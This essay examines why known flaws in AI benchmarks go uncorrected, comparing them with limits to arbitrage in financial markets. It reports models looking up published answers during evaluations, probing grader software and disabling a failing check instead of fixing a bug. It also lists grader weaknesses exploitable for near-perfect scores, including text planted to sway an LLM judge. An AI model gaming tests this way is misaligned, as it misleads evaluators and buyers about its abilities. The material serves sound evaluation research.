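# Why known flaws in AI evaluations go uncorrected, and what would make finding them pay

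## What an evaluation flaw is, and why its survival is puzzling

AI evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence system can do, how reliably it works and what harm it might cause. Developers, universities, companies and governments carry it out. They mostly use standardised tests that give every system the same tasks, but they also hire people to attack a system and report what breaks. An evaluation regime consists of the tests, their scoring rules, the rewards that depend on them and the institutions behind them. A flaw is a defect in that regime that lets a result differ from what the evaluation is meant to measure. For example, if a model scores well at repairing software because it has already seen the repairs, its score overstates its skill.

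Researchers have documented hundreds of such flaws. Many are easy to exploit, and some stay in place long after people in the field learn about them.

### Tests, rankings and paid attacks

The basic instrument of AI evaluation is the benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, defines a benchmark as a set of test data joined to a metric, a rule that turns a model's answers into a measure of success, usually a single number. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill that OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report or change request in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write the fix. Hidden tests are then run on the result. Some of them fail on the old code and should now pass, while the rest passed before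 and should still pass, to check that the fix broke nothing else. The model gets credit for a problem only if every test passes.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project, any visitor can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts millions of these votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength, much as chess ratings do.

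Models learn from text on the public internet, so organisers often keep some test material secret, which is called a holdout. The research group Epoch AI wrote 300 questions for its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath on commission from OpenAI, which owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI can see the questions and solutions except for a holdout of 50. If a model did far better on the other 250 than on the holdout, a likely reason would be that it had seen those questions before. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, keeps a private set of questions for the same kind of comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions that it built with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

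Humanity's Last Exam also had a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws. Under Scale AI's published terms, people could report major errors in questions or answers, and only the first to report an error could claim any reward. The organisers alone handled triage, which means deciding which reports were valid and how serious they were. Anyone who posted an error publicly was excluded from the programme. It closed on 21 March 2025.

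Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, often by having people question it live. A red-team contract is an agreement to pay specialists to do this. For example, a developer might pay a security firm a fixed fee to spend two weeks trying to get a new chatbot to give instructions for making a poison. The firm hands over a list of the methods that worked, and the developer decides what to fix. The firm earns its fee even if it finds nothing, unlike a bounty hunter, who is paid only for a qualifying report.

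### Who relies on the results

Benchmarks have moved money and attention for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the revival.

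Benchmark scores now have a much wider audience. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck and reorganises a team around the tool. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, technology chief executives recite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. Regulators have begun to use such tests too. Eriksson and colleagues report that, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose "systemic risks" and inform the accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

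AI developers are among the heaviest users of benchmarks. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that it draws on benchmark results for deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A flawed test of programming skill can therefore distort a judgement about whether a model is safe to release.

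### Four kinds of flaw

The plainest flaws are wrong answers and faulty tests. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong because its answer key had "$5". Flaws in programming tests are less obvious. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. These errors lower scores, but a test that checks too little can raise them by passing a half-finished repair.

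A test can also be flawed because its material has leaked, even if every question and answer is correct. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise them, but they will do better than students who have not seen them. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems added to the contest site before 5 September 2021, but solved none of those added later. Models can also find leaked answers during a test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its evaluation logs and found that models with internet access had looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles and submitted the answers.

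The scoring software may also be possible to fool. An evaluator wants to know whether a model fixed a bug, but the software can only check whether the tests pass, and CAISI found cases where a model passed the tests without fixing the bug. In one, the model disabled a failing check instead of repairing the cause of the failure. Reward hacking means an AI system raising its score without doing the intended task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor that looks for ways to do this, and it reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks.

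Finally, the rules of a leaderboard can favour some entrants. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a handful of companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Even if every vote was honest and every rating correctly computed, the best of 27 ratings will tend to owe more to luck than a single rating would. The favoured companies also collected more of the site's data, which they could use for training. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that the study grew out of their experience as entrants.

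Flaws of different kinds can make each other worse. A test that demands an unstated detail is unfair because it fails good work. It can also reward prior exposure to the answer, even though it looks impossible to exploit, because a model that saw the original repair during training may remember the detail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned the undocumented requirement and the software version that had introduced it.

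### The puzzle

If a flaw is easy to exploit and a lot of money or prestige depends on the result, one would expect it not to last long. Developers might all exploit it, until scores were so plainly inflated that nobody trusted the test. Or the people who rely on the score, and who lose when it misleads them, might pay someone to find the flaw and remove it.

Ignorance does not explain why flaws survive in some of the best-documented cases, because the companies reporting the scores knew about the problem. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI, on its launch page for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, reported a score on SWE-Bench Pro, the successor to SWE-bench Verified, with a note beside it about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic reported its score for Claude Opus 4.7 with a similar footnote.

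Some of the errors are large enough to matter. Stanford HAI describes one comparison in which the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second place after researchers revised the benchmark.

Known flaws do sometimes get corrected. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after publishing it, and in July it withdrew its recommendation of the successor as well. Epoch AI released a corrected FrontierMath in June 2026. The puzzle is why correction takes so long and why it seems to depend on somebody volunteering. Correcting a flaw takes much more work than exploiting it. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems, more than 800 reviews in total. The audit gave OpenAI a reason to abandon the benchmark but did not produce a repaired version. AI tools have since made the first search for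 suspect questions much less work, though people still have to confirm what the tools flag.

### Exploiting, correcting and getting paid

The expectation that easy gains disappear comes from financial markets, where, in the textbook case, the trade that earns a profit also helps correct the price. If a share worth $10 sells for $8, a trader who knows its value can buy it, and the purchase helps push the price up. If the price reaches $10, the trader has made $2 and the pricing error is gone. Trading on a wrong price in this way is arbitrage in the broad sense. The trader needs no permission, and nobody has to set up a reward. Real markets fall short of this in ways that economists call limits to arbitrage.

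Suppose a benchmark has 100 bugs and a model can repair 60 of them, but a flaw would let it pass 15 more without repairing them. If the developer leaves the flaw alone, the published score is 60, which is correct. If the developer exploits it, the score is 75, which is 15 too high. A rival model that also repairs 60, but whose developer did not exploit the flaw, then looks clearly worse to a buyer, even though the two models are equally good at repairing bugs. CAISI makes the same point about loopholes in general, saying that they penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the task.

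The trader profits when the error is corrected, whereas the developer with the inflated score profits for as long as the error remains and readers believe the score. Exploiting an evaluation flaw can still lead to its correction if so many entrants do it that the scores become absurd, but that outcome is against the exploiters' interest. Wang and colleagues were correcting flaws when they built exploits to publish the weaknesses and patch some of them, though someone else could use the same method to sell a model.

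A trader can exploit a flaw, correct it and get paid for doing so in a single trade. In an evaluation, who can exploit a flaw, who can correct it and who is rewarded for doing either are separate questions. Correction also involves both exposing the flaw and repairing it, which often take different powers. The table sorts the four kinds of flaw by who can act on them. This classification is inferred from the cases above and is not an established one.

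| Kind of flaw | Who can exploit it | Who can expose it | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or faulty tests | Entrants whose models pass tests that check too little, or remember a requirement nobody stated | Anyone who can read the questions and answers | The benchmark's maintainers |
| Leaked test material | Developers who train on it, knowingly or not; models that look answers up during the test | Developers, who know their training data; outsiders who probe a model's memory | The maintainers, though only by replacing the material |
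| Scoring software that can be fooled | The tested model, or its developer | Anyone who can read the scoring code or the logs | The maintainers |
| Rules that favour some entrants | The favoured entrants | The operator; outsiders with enough data | The operator |

A flaw can be exploited without any person planning it. CyberScoop reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI searched for solutions online or probed the evaluation software for the answer. The model doesn't benefit from this, but its developer gets the credit if nobody notices. A developer can also benefit from an accidental leak, when its training data happens to include the answers.

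Fewer people can correct a flaw than can report one. An outsider can publish a criticism of an open benchmark but cannot change its answer key. The operator of a ranking can at least stop counting a bad test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, and that it did so before OpenAI withdrew its support for the test. A holdout keeps questions away from models, but also from people who might spot mistakes in them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and only twelve of the 338 problems now in the set are public. Outsiders other than OpenAI, which has access to a subset, had little chance of finding errors in the private problems.

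The two sides differ most in how they are paid. Exploiting a flaw needs no specially designed reward, because a higher score already brings in customers and investors. Someone who corrects a flaw, unlike a trader, has no position that rises in value when the truth comes out, so somebody has to decide to pay them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the Stanford study, says that benchmarks serve a public good. Economists use that term for something that benefits people whether or not they contribute to it, so each has a reason to leave the upkeep to others. Koyejo and his colleague Sang Truong have offered to help benchmark developers find errors. Stanford HAI reports that most developers acknowledge the need but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

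Even organisers who pay for error reports may make firmer promises to pay for other work. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered half a million dollars for questions that stumped the models, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. They did not guarantee a reward for any report of an error in those questions, however serious the error.

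## Why cheap profits go untaken in financial markets

The trader who buys a $10 share for $8 must first have the $8. Textbook arbitrage requires no capital, because the trader buys an asset in one market and simultaneously sells it at a higher price in another, so the sale pays for the purchase. The trade also carries no risk, and as long as anyone can make it, the price difference cannot last. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argued that almost no real trade works like this. Real arbitrage requires money and can lose it, and the money usually belongs to someone other than the trader.

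### A sure profit that needs capital

Their opening example uses futures contracts, which set a price today for something delivered later. Suppose that exchanges in London and Frankfurt offer identical contracts for German government bonds, known as Bunds. The contract costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. On the delivery date the two commitments cancel out, and the trader keeps DM5,000 however bond prices have moved.

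The exchanges require deposits first, DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt, and they collect losses and pay out gains as prices move. If both prices soon meet at DM242,500, the trader receives DM2,500 from each exchange and gets the deposits back. But if the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same, the trader owes the Frankfurt exchange DM5,000 at once. The original profit is still certain for anyone who can wait, and a new trade at these prices would earn DM10,000. But a trader who cannot raise the DM5,000 has to close the position at a loss.

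The real contracts differed slightly in trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so even this trade carried some extra risk.

The classic theory of efficient markets implicitly relies on a very large number of small traders, each with a little money at stake, who could bear such losses. Shleifer and Vishny object that millions of small traders do not know enough to spot the errors. A fairly small number of specialists do most arbitrage, using money from banks, endowments and wealthy people, who have only a limited understanding of the trades.

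### The three-period model

Shleifer and Vishny modeled this with a single unit of one asset and three dates. The asset's true value is V. Noise traders act on mistaken beliefs, which in this model are too pessimistic. Arbitrageurs are specialists who know V. Outside investors do not know V and do not trade the asset, but they decide which arbitrageurs to fund. At date 3 the noise traders also learn V and the price equals V, so an arbitrageur who can hold the asset until then is certain to profit.

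The prices at the first two dates are:

p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2

p1 and p2 are the asset's prices at dates 1 and 2. S1 and S2 measure the noise traders' pessimism, as the amount by which the money they put into the asset falls short of V. Arbitrageurs manage F1 at date 1 and invest D1 of it. At date 2 they manage F2, and they invest all of it if the asset is still underpriced, because the price can only go up. Since there is one unit of the asset, its price is the sum of the money that the two groups put into it. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the arbitrageurs never have enough money to raise the price to V on their own.

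A third equation gives the arbitrageurs' money at date 2:

F2 = F1 − aD1(1 − p2/p1)

The part in brackets is the fraction by which the price has fallen since date 1, so multiplying it by D1 gives the arbitrageurs' loss. The number a measures how strongly investors react to results. If a is 1, the fund shrinks only by the amount it lost. If a is 1.2, investors also withdraw 20 cents for every dollar lost. When the price rises, the bracket is negative and the fund grows.

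In the paper's worked example, V = 1, F1 = 0.2, a = 1.2 and S1 = 0.3. The arbitrageurs invest everything at date 1, so p1 = 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is 0.1 below the asset's true value. At date 2 the noise traders may correct their mistake, in which case the price rises to 1 and the fund grows to about 0.227. Otherwise their pessimism deepens to S2 = 0.4. The lower price then shrinks the fund, which lowers the price further, so the last two equations have to be solved together, giving F2 = 0.1636 and p2 = 0.7636.

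If the arbitrageurs could replace the money they lost, they would again have 0.2 to invest and the price would be 0.8. The table compares this case with the worked example and adds three others calculated from the same equations.

| Funding after the loss | Arbitrageurs' money at date 2 | Price at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageurs replace what they lost | 0.2000 | 0.8000 |
| They cannot replace it, but investors withdraw nothing (a = 1) | 0.1714 | 0.7714 |
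| Investors withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost (a = 1.2) | 0.1636 | 0.7636 |
| Investors withdraw a dollar per dollar lost (a = 2) | 0.1200 | 0.7200 |
| There are no arbitrageurs | 0 | 0.6000 |

In the worked example, most of the extra pricing error arises because the arbitrageurs cannot raise new money, and the withdrawals add less than a cent. The price is still much closer to the true value than it would be without arbitrageurs.

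### Why specialists sell when the opportunity is best

A dollar invested at date 1, at a price of 0.9, grows to about $1.11 by date 3. A dollar invested at date 2, at 0.7636, grows to about $1.31 without risk. Arbitrageurs would like to buy more at the lower price, but they have to sell. Their 0.2 bought 22.2% of the asset at date 1, and the 0.1636 they have at date 2 is enough to hold only 21.4%. They sell about 4% of their holding here, but would sell a quarter of it if a were 2. Shleifer and Vishny prove that arbitrageurs always have to sell if they invested everything at date 1, the error deepens and a is greater than 1. The price then falls by more than pessimism rises. In the example, pessimism rises by 0.1 and the price falls by 0.136.

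The investors who withdraw are behaving rationally. The loss might be random, might come from bad luck with the noise traders, or might mean that the manager is no good. Investors have little besides past returns to judge by, because arbitrageurs keep their methods secret and most outsiders could not evaluate them anyway. If investors knew for certain that the manager was skilled, a loss of this kind would make them expect a higher return next time. Performance-based funding, which Shleifer and Vishny call performance-based arbitrage, means that backers judge a specialist by recent results because they cannot judge the work itself.

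They think something like this happened to the shares of commercial banks in 1990 and 1991. As prices fell, funds that specialised in cheap shares bought heavily. Prices kept falling, many of these funds lost most of their money, and their forced sales pushed prices down further. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds had not survived to benefit.

Mutual funds provide more systematic evidence. *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of the theory by Gromb and Vayanos (2010), describes work by Coval and Stafford on funds that had to sell shares because their investors were withdrawing money. The shares most exposed to these sales did 7.9% worse than expected over the quarter of the sales and the one before, then 6.1% better than expected over the following year. Bad news about the companies would not explain such a predictable recovery. These were ordinary mutual funds, so the evidence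 supports the link between withdrawals and prices more directly than it supports the rest of the model.

Arbitrageurs who foresee that pessimism could deepen may keep some cash in reserve at date 1. In the example, a dollar invested at date 1 gains 11 cents if the price recovers. If pessimism deepens and the price falls, the dollar loses 15 cents, which could have earned another 31% at the lower price, so the full loss is about 20 cents. Investing everything therefore makes sense until the probability of deeper pessimism reaches about a third (Shleifer and Vishny give 0.35).

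Above that threshold, the arbitrageurs keep some cash in reserve. At q = 0.5 they invest 0.1743 of their 0.2, and the price at date 1 is 0.8743 instead of 0.9. If pessimism then deepens, the price falls only to 0.7766, because they still have cash to invest. The possibility of a worse error therefore leaves the price further from the true value even before anyone has lost money.

### Noise-trader risk

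Noise-trader risk is the risk that a wrong price becomes more wrong before it corrects. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, isolated it with two imaginary assets that pay the same fixed dividend for ever. Anyone can exchange the first asset for a fixed amount of goods at any time, so its price never moves. The supply of the second is fixed, so its price depends on demand. Each generation of investors buys when young and has to sell when old, at whatever price the next generation will pay. That price depends partly on the mood of the next generation's noise traders, which nobody can predict. The second asset can therefore sell for less than the first simply because the next generation might pay even less for it.

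This depends on investors having short horizons. An investor who could wait for the mood to pass would buy at the low price and hold. De Long and colleagues suggest that frequent performance reviews may make money managers with long careers behave as though their careers were short.

The economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued that noise traders could not affect prices for long. Traders who are wrong enough to move prices buy high and sell low, so they should run out of money. De Long and colleagues reply that noise traders who are, on average, too optimistic hold more of the risky asset than careful investors do. They may therefore earn a higher average return for bearing a risk that they created themselves.

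However, Gromb and Vayanos point out that the price gap between two equivalent assets lasts only if arbitrageurs are short-lived and the market has no final date. Even then, according to work they cite by Lowenstein and Willard, the gap disappears if the model determines interest rates, rules out negative prices or limits borrowing. Gromb and Vayanos still regard noise-trader risk as an important obstacle to arbitrage.

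### Fundamental risk and the cost of the trade

The Bund trader and the arbitrageurs in the three-date model know what their assets are worth. Most traders also face fundamental risk, the risk that the true value turns out to be different from what they expected. A trader who thinks a carmaker's shares are too cheap can buy them and sell shares in another carmaker, which protects against bad news for the whole industry but not against a fire at the first company's factory.

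Gromb and Vayanos put this into a formula. Suppose that other investors insist on buying u units of an asset at any price, and arbitrageurs have to supply them. The price is then:

p = d + ασ²(1 − ρ²)u

Here d is the payoff that arbitrageurs expect from the asset, α is their dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the payoff, which measures its uncertainty. ρ is the correlation between this payoff and that of a second, correctly priced asset that arbitrageurs use as a hedge. If ρ is 1, the two payoffs move together perfectly and the error vanishes. If ρ is 0.9, the error is still 19% of what it would be without the hedge.

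Arbitrage can also fail because the trade costs too much, even when the error is obvious. On 2 March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold some of its shares in Palm, a maker of handheld computers, to the public. It said it would give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145. It closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $22 billion, and the mismatch lasted about two months.

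To profit, a trader had to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them and buying them back later to return them. Research that Gromb and Vayanos cite found that borrowing Palm shares was expensive enough to stop arbitrageurs from exploiting the error. In their own model, an asset can stay overpriced by the full cost of selling it short, even if everybody knows that another asset has identical payoffs.

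### Paying people to find out

It took little research to see that 3Com was too cheap. Most pricing errors are harder to find, and looking for them costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that this cost alone prevents prices from being perfect. If prices reflected everything informed traders knew, anyone could learn it from the prices for free, so nobody would pay to gather it. But prices can't reflect information that nobody has gathered.

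In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders choose whether to pay to learn part of what a risky asset will return. Those who pay buy more when the news is good, which raises the price and reveals some of what they know. Random changes in the asset's supply hide the rest, since other traders cannot tell whether a price is high because of good news or a shortage. As more traders pay for information, prices reveal more and the advantage of paying shrinks, until informed traders do no better, after their costs, than uninformed ones. Some mispricing has to remain in this equilibrium, because informed traders cover their costs by trading on it. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

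In this model, cheaper information makes prices more accurate. More randomness in supply does not ultimately make them less accurate, because it hides informed trading better. That makes information more profitable, and enough additional traders buy it to offset the randomness. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results for one set of preferences and probabilities and conjectured that they hold more generally.

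### Ideas that nobody can own

A trader who has found an error but lacks the money to exploit it could go to a backer who understands the trade. Such a backer would not mistake bad luck for incompetence, which would solve the problem in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but could copy the trade because no patent covers a trading idea. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem more generally. Buyers will not pay for an idea until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

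Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, model a trader who has an idea for a trade but little money, and a bank with plenty of money. Suppose, for illustration, that the price impact in their equations is 1, the trader's trading limit is 1 and the imbalance in noise traders' demand is 8. A trader who keeps the idea secret earns 6. With enough of the bank's money, the two could earn 8 together. But once the bank has heard the idea, it can refuse to lend and make the trade itself, in which case the bank earns 4.5 and the trader earns 3. The trader expects this and keeps quiet, so the trade stays too small and both sides miss a possible gain.

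A bank that wants traders to keep bringing it ideas has a reason not to steal them. But it may still steal an unusually good idea, because the immediate profit can exceed what its reputation would earn it from average ideas later. Traders can therefore trust the bank with modest ideas but have to keep their best ones secret. Competition between banks can make this worse by reducing the profit an honest bank can expect from later deals.

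Arbitrageurs may also delay or miss profitable trades because they want to keep their methods from rivals. Makarov and Plantin (2012), in *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage*, consider traders who can each hold only one position at a time but together have enough money to exploit every opportunity. A trader who holds one position and finds a second could sell the first to a rival at a profit and take the second. But the trader would have to explain the first position to sell it, and the rival would learn how to find similar trades. Sometimes the lost future business costs more than the sale brings in, so the trader lets the second opportunity wait and may miss it.

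In Makarov and Plantin's model, arbitrageurs choose secrecy when their trades take a moderate time to pay off. The range of payoff times that leads to secrecy is wider when anyone who knows the method can easily find the trades. Their example is algorithmic trading firms, which are reluctant to show their code even to regulators. There is less reason to keep a one-off idea secret, because there is no future business to protect. Greg Lippmann, a trader at Deutsche Bank, bet early against risky American mortgages and then told many other investors about the idea. An arbitrageur who has already taken a position gains when others copy it, because their trades move the price in the arbitrageur's favor. Short sellers who publish their evidence against a company rely on the same effect.

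### Skilled traders and lucky imitators

Shleifer and Vishny doubt that skilled arbitrageurs could solve the problem by proving their skill with a contract that unskilled ones would refuse. Such a contract might have them charge very little up front, take a share of the profits and cover part of any loss. But after a loss, an arbitrageur may not have the money to pay their part, and many arbitrageurs are unsure how skilled they are.

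They also report a model by their research assistant, Matthew Ellman, in which even strong incentives fail to separate skilled arbitrageurs from imitators. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a skilled trader succeeds 60% of the time and could earn $300,000 in another job. A contract that pays only for success has to offer at least $500,000 to attract them. An imitator who succeeds 30% of the time by luck can expect $150,000 from the same contract, and will apply too if their next best job pays $100,000.

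A penalty for failure would help. With a bonus of $580,000 for success and a fine of $120,000 for failure, the skilled trader still expects $300,000, but the imitator expects only $90,000 and stays away. But the fine only works if people can pay it, and limited liability, the rule that people can lose no more than they put in, protects the imitator from a fine that large. Better traders also have better alternatives, so the bonus that attracts them will always look generous to someone with worse ones.

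Shleifer and Vishny note that most managers of pension and mutual funds receive a fixed percentage of the money they manage and rarely a share of the gains. Hedge fund managers usually get a large share of the gains, but Shleifer and Vishny knew of no cases where managers had raised that share and cut their fees to stop investors from leaving.

### Which markets attract arbitrage

Specialists prefer markets where they can value assets with some confidence and profit quickly. In 1997, Shleifer and Vishny observed that professional arbitrage seemed concentrated in bonds and foreign exchange. A bond's future payments are nearly certain, so traders can calculate what one bond should cost relative to another. Currencies are harder to value, but when a central bank defends an exchange rate that the market would not support, traders can tell that the price is wrong and may not have to wait long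 to profit.

Shares are harder to value, and errors in their prices take longer to correct. Value shares, which are cheap relative to measures such as a company's earnings or assets, have historically earned more than fashionable ones. But a broad collection of them had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in any single year, and much better odds over five years. A manager whose reputation depends on the next year or two may sensibly pass up this profit.

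Specialists do not always avoid volatile markets. If noise traders cause all the volatility, a market that is twice as volatile may offer twice the profit per dollar, so a trader can invest half as much for the same risk and reward. Specialists stay away when the volatility comes from real uncertainty about value or when a pricing error takes years to correct. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect the errors that last to be unpredictable and risky to bet against.

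### Objections to the theory

Shleifer and Vishny consider reasons why the pressure to sell might be weaker than in their model. Investors may be slow to withdraw, and a fund with several unrelated trades is unlikely to lose on all of them at once. But they argue that lenders usually demand their money as soon as the assets behind a loan lose too much value, and that a boss who is unsure about a subordinate may close the subordinate's losing position early. Some arbitrageurs will also sell before anyone forces them to, because they fear that a further loss would bring much larger withdrawals.

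If enough other arbitrageurs with independent funds bought when the price fell, the original ones would not need to sell. Shleifer and Vishny answer that arbitrage is specialised, and that traders from other markets lack the experience and reputation to step in with other people's money. This answer may now be weaker. Makarov and Plantin point out that finance has since attracted much skill and capital, so they, like Kondo and Papanikolaou, looked for reasons arbitrage might fail even when money is plentiful.

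Funds can also protect themselves from withdrawals by contract. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, studied hedge funds between 1994 and 2007. In 22% of their 4,426 annual observations, the fund had a lockup, a period, typically a year, during which new investors could not take their money out. After a bad year, funds without a lockup lost about 13% of their assets to withdrawals, compared with about 7% for funds with one. Funds with a lockup also earned higher returns the following year.

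This shows that some specialists can raise money that investors agree not to withdraw quickly, but not that lockups caused the better returns. Funds choose their own terms, and Hombert and Thesmar's model implies that those in markets with larger potential errors will choose more protection from withdrawals. Most funds also had little such protection. On average an investor could withdraw a dollar after about three months, and even in funds with lockups the average was only eight and a half months. Shleifer and Vishny had suggested that protection is limited because investors do not want to be stuck with a bad manager.

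Constrained arbitrage can still reduce mispricing. *Asset Mispricing, Arbitrage, and Volatility* (Emmons and Schmid, 2002) reworks the model with a hedge fund that charges realistic fees and reinvests its own earnings. In its example, the true value is 1, and pessimism at date 2 is equally likely to have doubled or vanished. The fund raises the average price at date 2 from 0.8 to about 0.89, almost regardless of how strongly investors react to losses. If pessimism deepens, the price falls 25% without the fund and less than half that much with it.

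A more theoretical criticism is that most of these models assume the funding limits instead of deriving them. Gromb and Vayanos observe that papers on limits to one source of funding, either borrowing or shareholders' money, usually rule out the other source entirely. Until someone derives both limits from a common cause, it is hard to know which ones a regulator or a better contract could remove.

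### How far the theory carries over to AI evaluation

These economists wrote about financial markets, so the matches in the table are inferences by analogy. A match is close if the same obstacle could plausibly arise in testing AI systems, and doubtful if the obstacle depends on a feature of markets that evaluations may lack.

| In finance | Nearest counterpart in AI evaluation | How good is the match? |
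|---|---|---|
| True value and price | A model's real ability and its published score | Close, except that no fixed date arrives when everyone learns the true ability |
| Noise traders | Buyers and investors who take scores at face value | Doubtful: their beliefs move prices in a market, but do not change a benchmark score |
| Arbitrageurs | People who can find and expose flaws | Doubtful: they usually hold nothing that gains value when the error is corrected |
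| Noise-trader risk | An inflated score that rises further before anyone corrects it | Doubtful: the error can grow, but the finder loses money only by having a stake in the correction |
| Performance-based funding | Clients who judge testers by how many flaws they have found lately | Close: clients often cannot tell a sound system from a weak test |
| Implementation costs | Expert time, computing and access to secret test material | Close |
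| Costly information that prices give away | An audit that costs money and helps everyone once it is public | Close |
| Ideas without legal protection | A flaw report that the recipient can use without paying | Close |
| Lucky imitators | Testers who find something by chance, or send in plausible but worthless reports | Close |

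## How easily benchmarks are exploited, and what happens once a flaw is known

The comparison with finance assumes that AI evaluations contain easy gains that nobody takes. Several audits confirm that many evaluations are very easy to exploit, but only some of the flaws seem to have gone unused. Others had already raised published scores before outsiders noticed.

### An automated search for exploits

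The strongest evidence comes from benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had built a program to exploit eight of these benchmarks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The program solved no tasks but scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of them. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, where agents operate ordinary desktop software.

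The same team, Wang and colleagues, published its study of ten benchmarks in May. Their auditor, BenchJack, directs Anthropic's Claude Code, a commercial programming agent, through three stages. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and notes each point where the scoring software relies on something a tested model could influence. It then looks for eight kinds of weakness that the researchers compiled from past incidents. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit, studies the tasks where the exploit failed, and tries again.

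The exploit could not alter the benchmark in advance. It had to start the test in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test. However, BenchJack could study the benchmark's code beforehand, which a model under test may not be able to do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might struggle to construct some of the exploits, and that the study does not show leading models using them in normal runs.

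AgentBench was the only one of the ten benchmarks without a near-perfect score. It combines five kinds of task, and the exploit there passed all 300 tasks of one kind and none of the other 603.

BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws. The exploits are firmer evidence than this count, because the researchers could run them and see the score, whereas some of the listed flaws could not raise a score on their own. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. One flaw that affected every task could be enough to pass nearly all of them, while the many single-task flaws hardly changed the total score.

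### The eight kinds of weakness

Some of the weaknesses concern what the agent can access. It may run on the same computer as the grader, the software that scores its work, which could let it interfere with the scoring. The correct answers may be online or stored somewhere the agent can read them. The agent may also have permissions that the task doesn't require, such as full control of the computer.

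Other flaws arise when the grader trusts what the agent submits. A grader may run the agent's answer as code, or accept a record of passed tests that the agent could have written itself. In benchmarks graded by a language model, an answer can include text that leads the model to give it a good mark.

The remaining two kinds are poor scoring rules. A grader may search an answer for the right word and ignore everything else, or it may skip a check in some cases, so it misses some failures. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, gives an example of lax scoring from WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites. An agent was asked how long a route would take and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes. That review had already found severe problems in eight of ten popular agent benchmarks before BenchJack's results came out.

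Finding such flaws can take little work. Wang and colleagues turned their list into 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One check is to run an agent that returns only empty answers. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring is faulty.

### What happened when the researchers repaired the benchmarks

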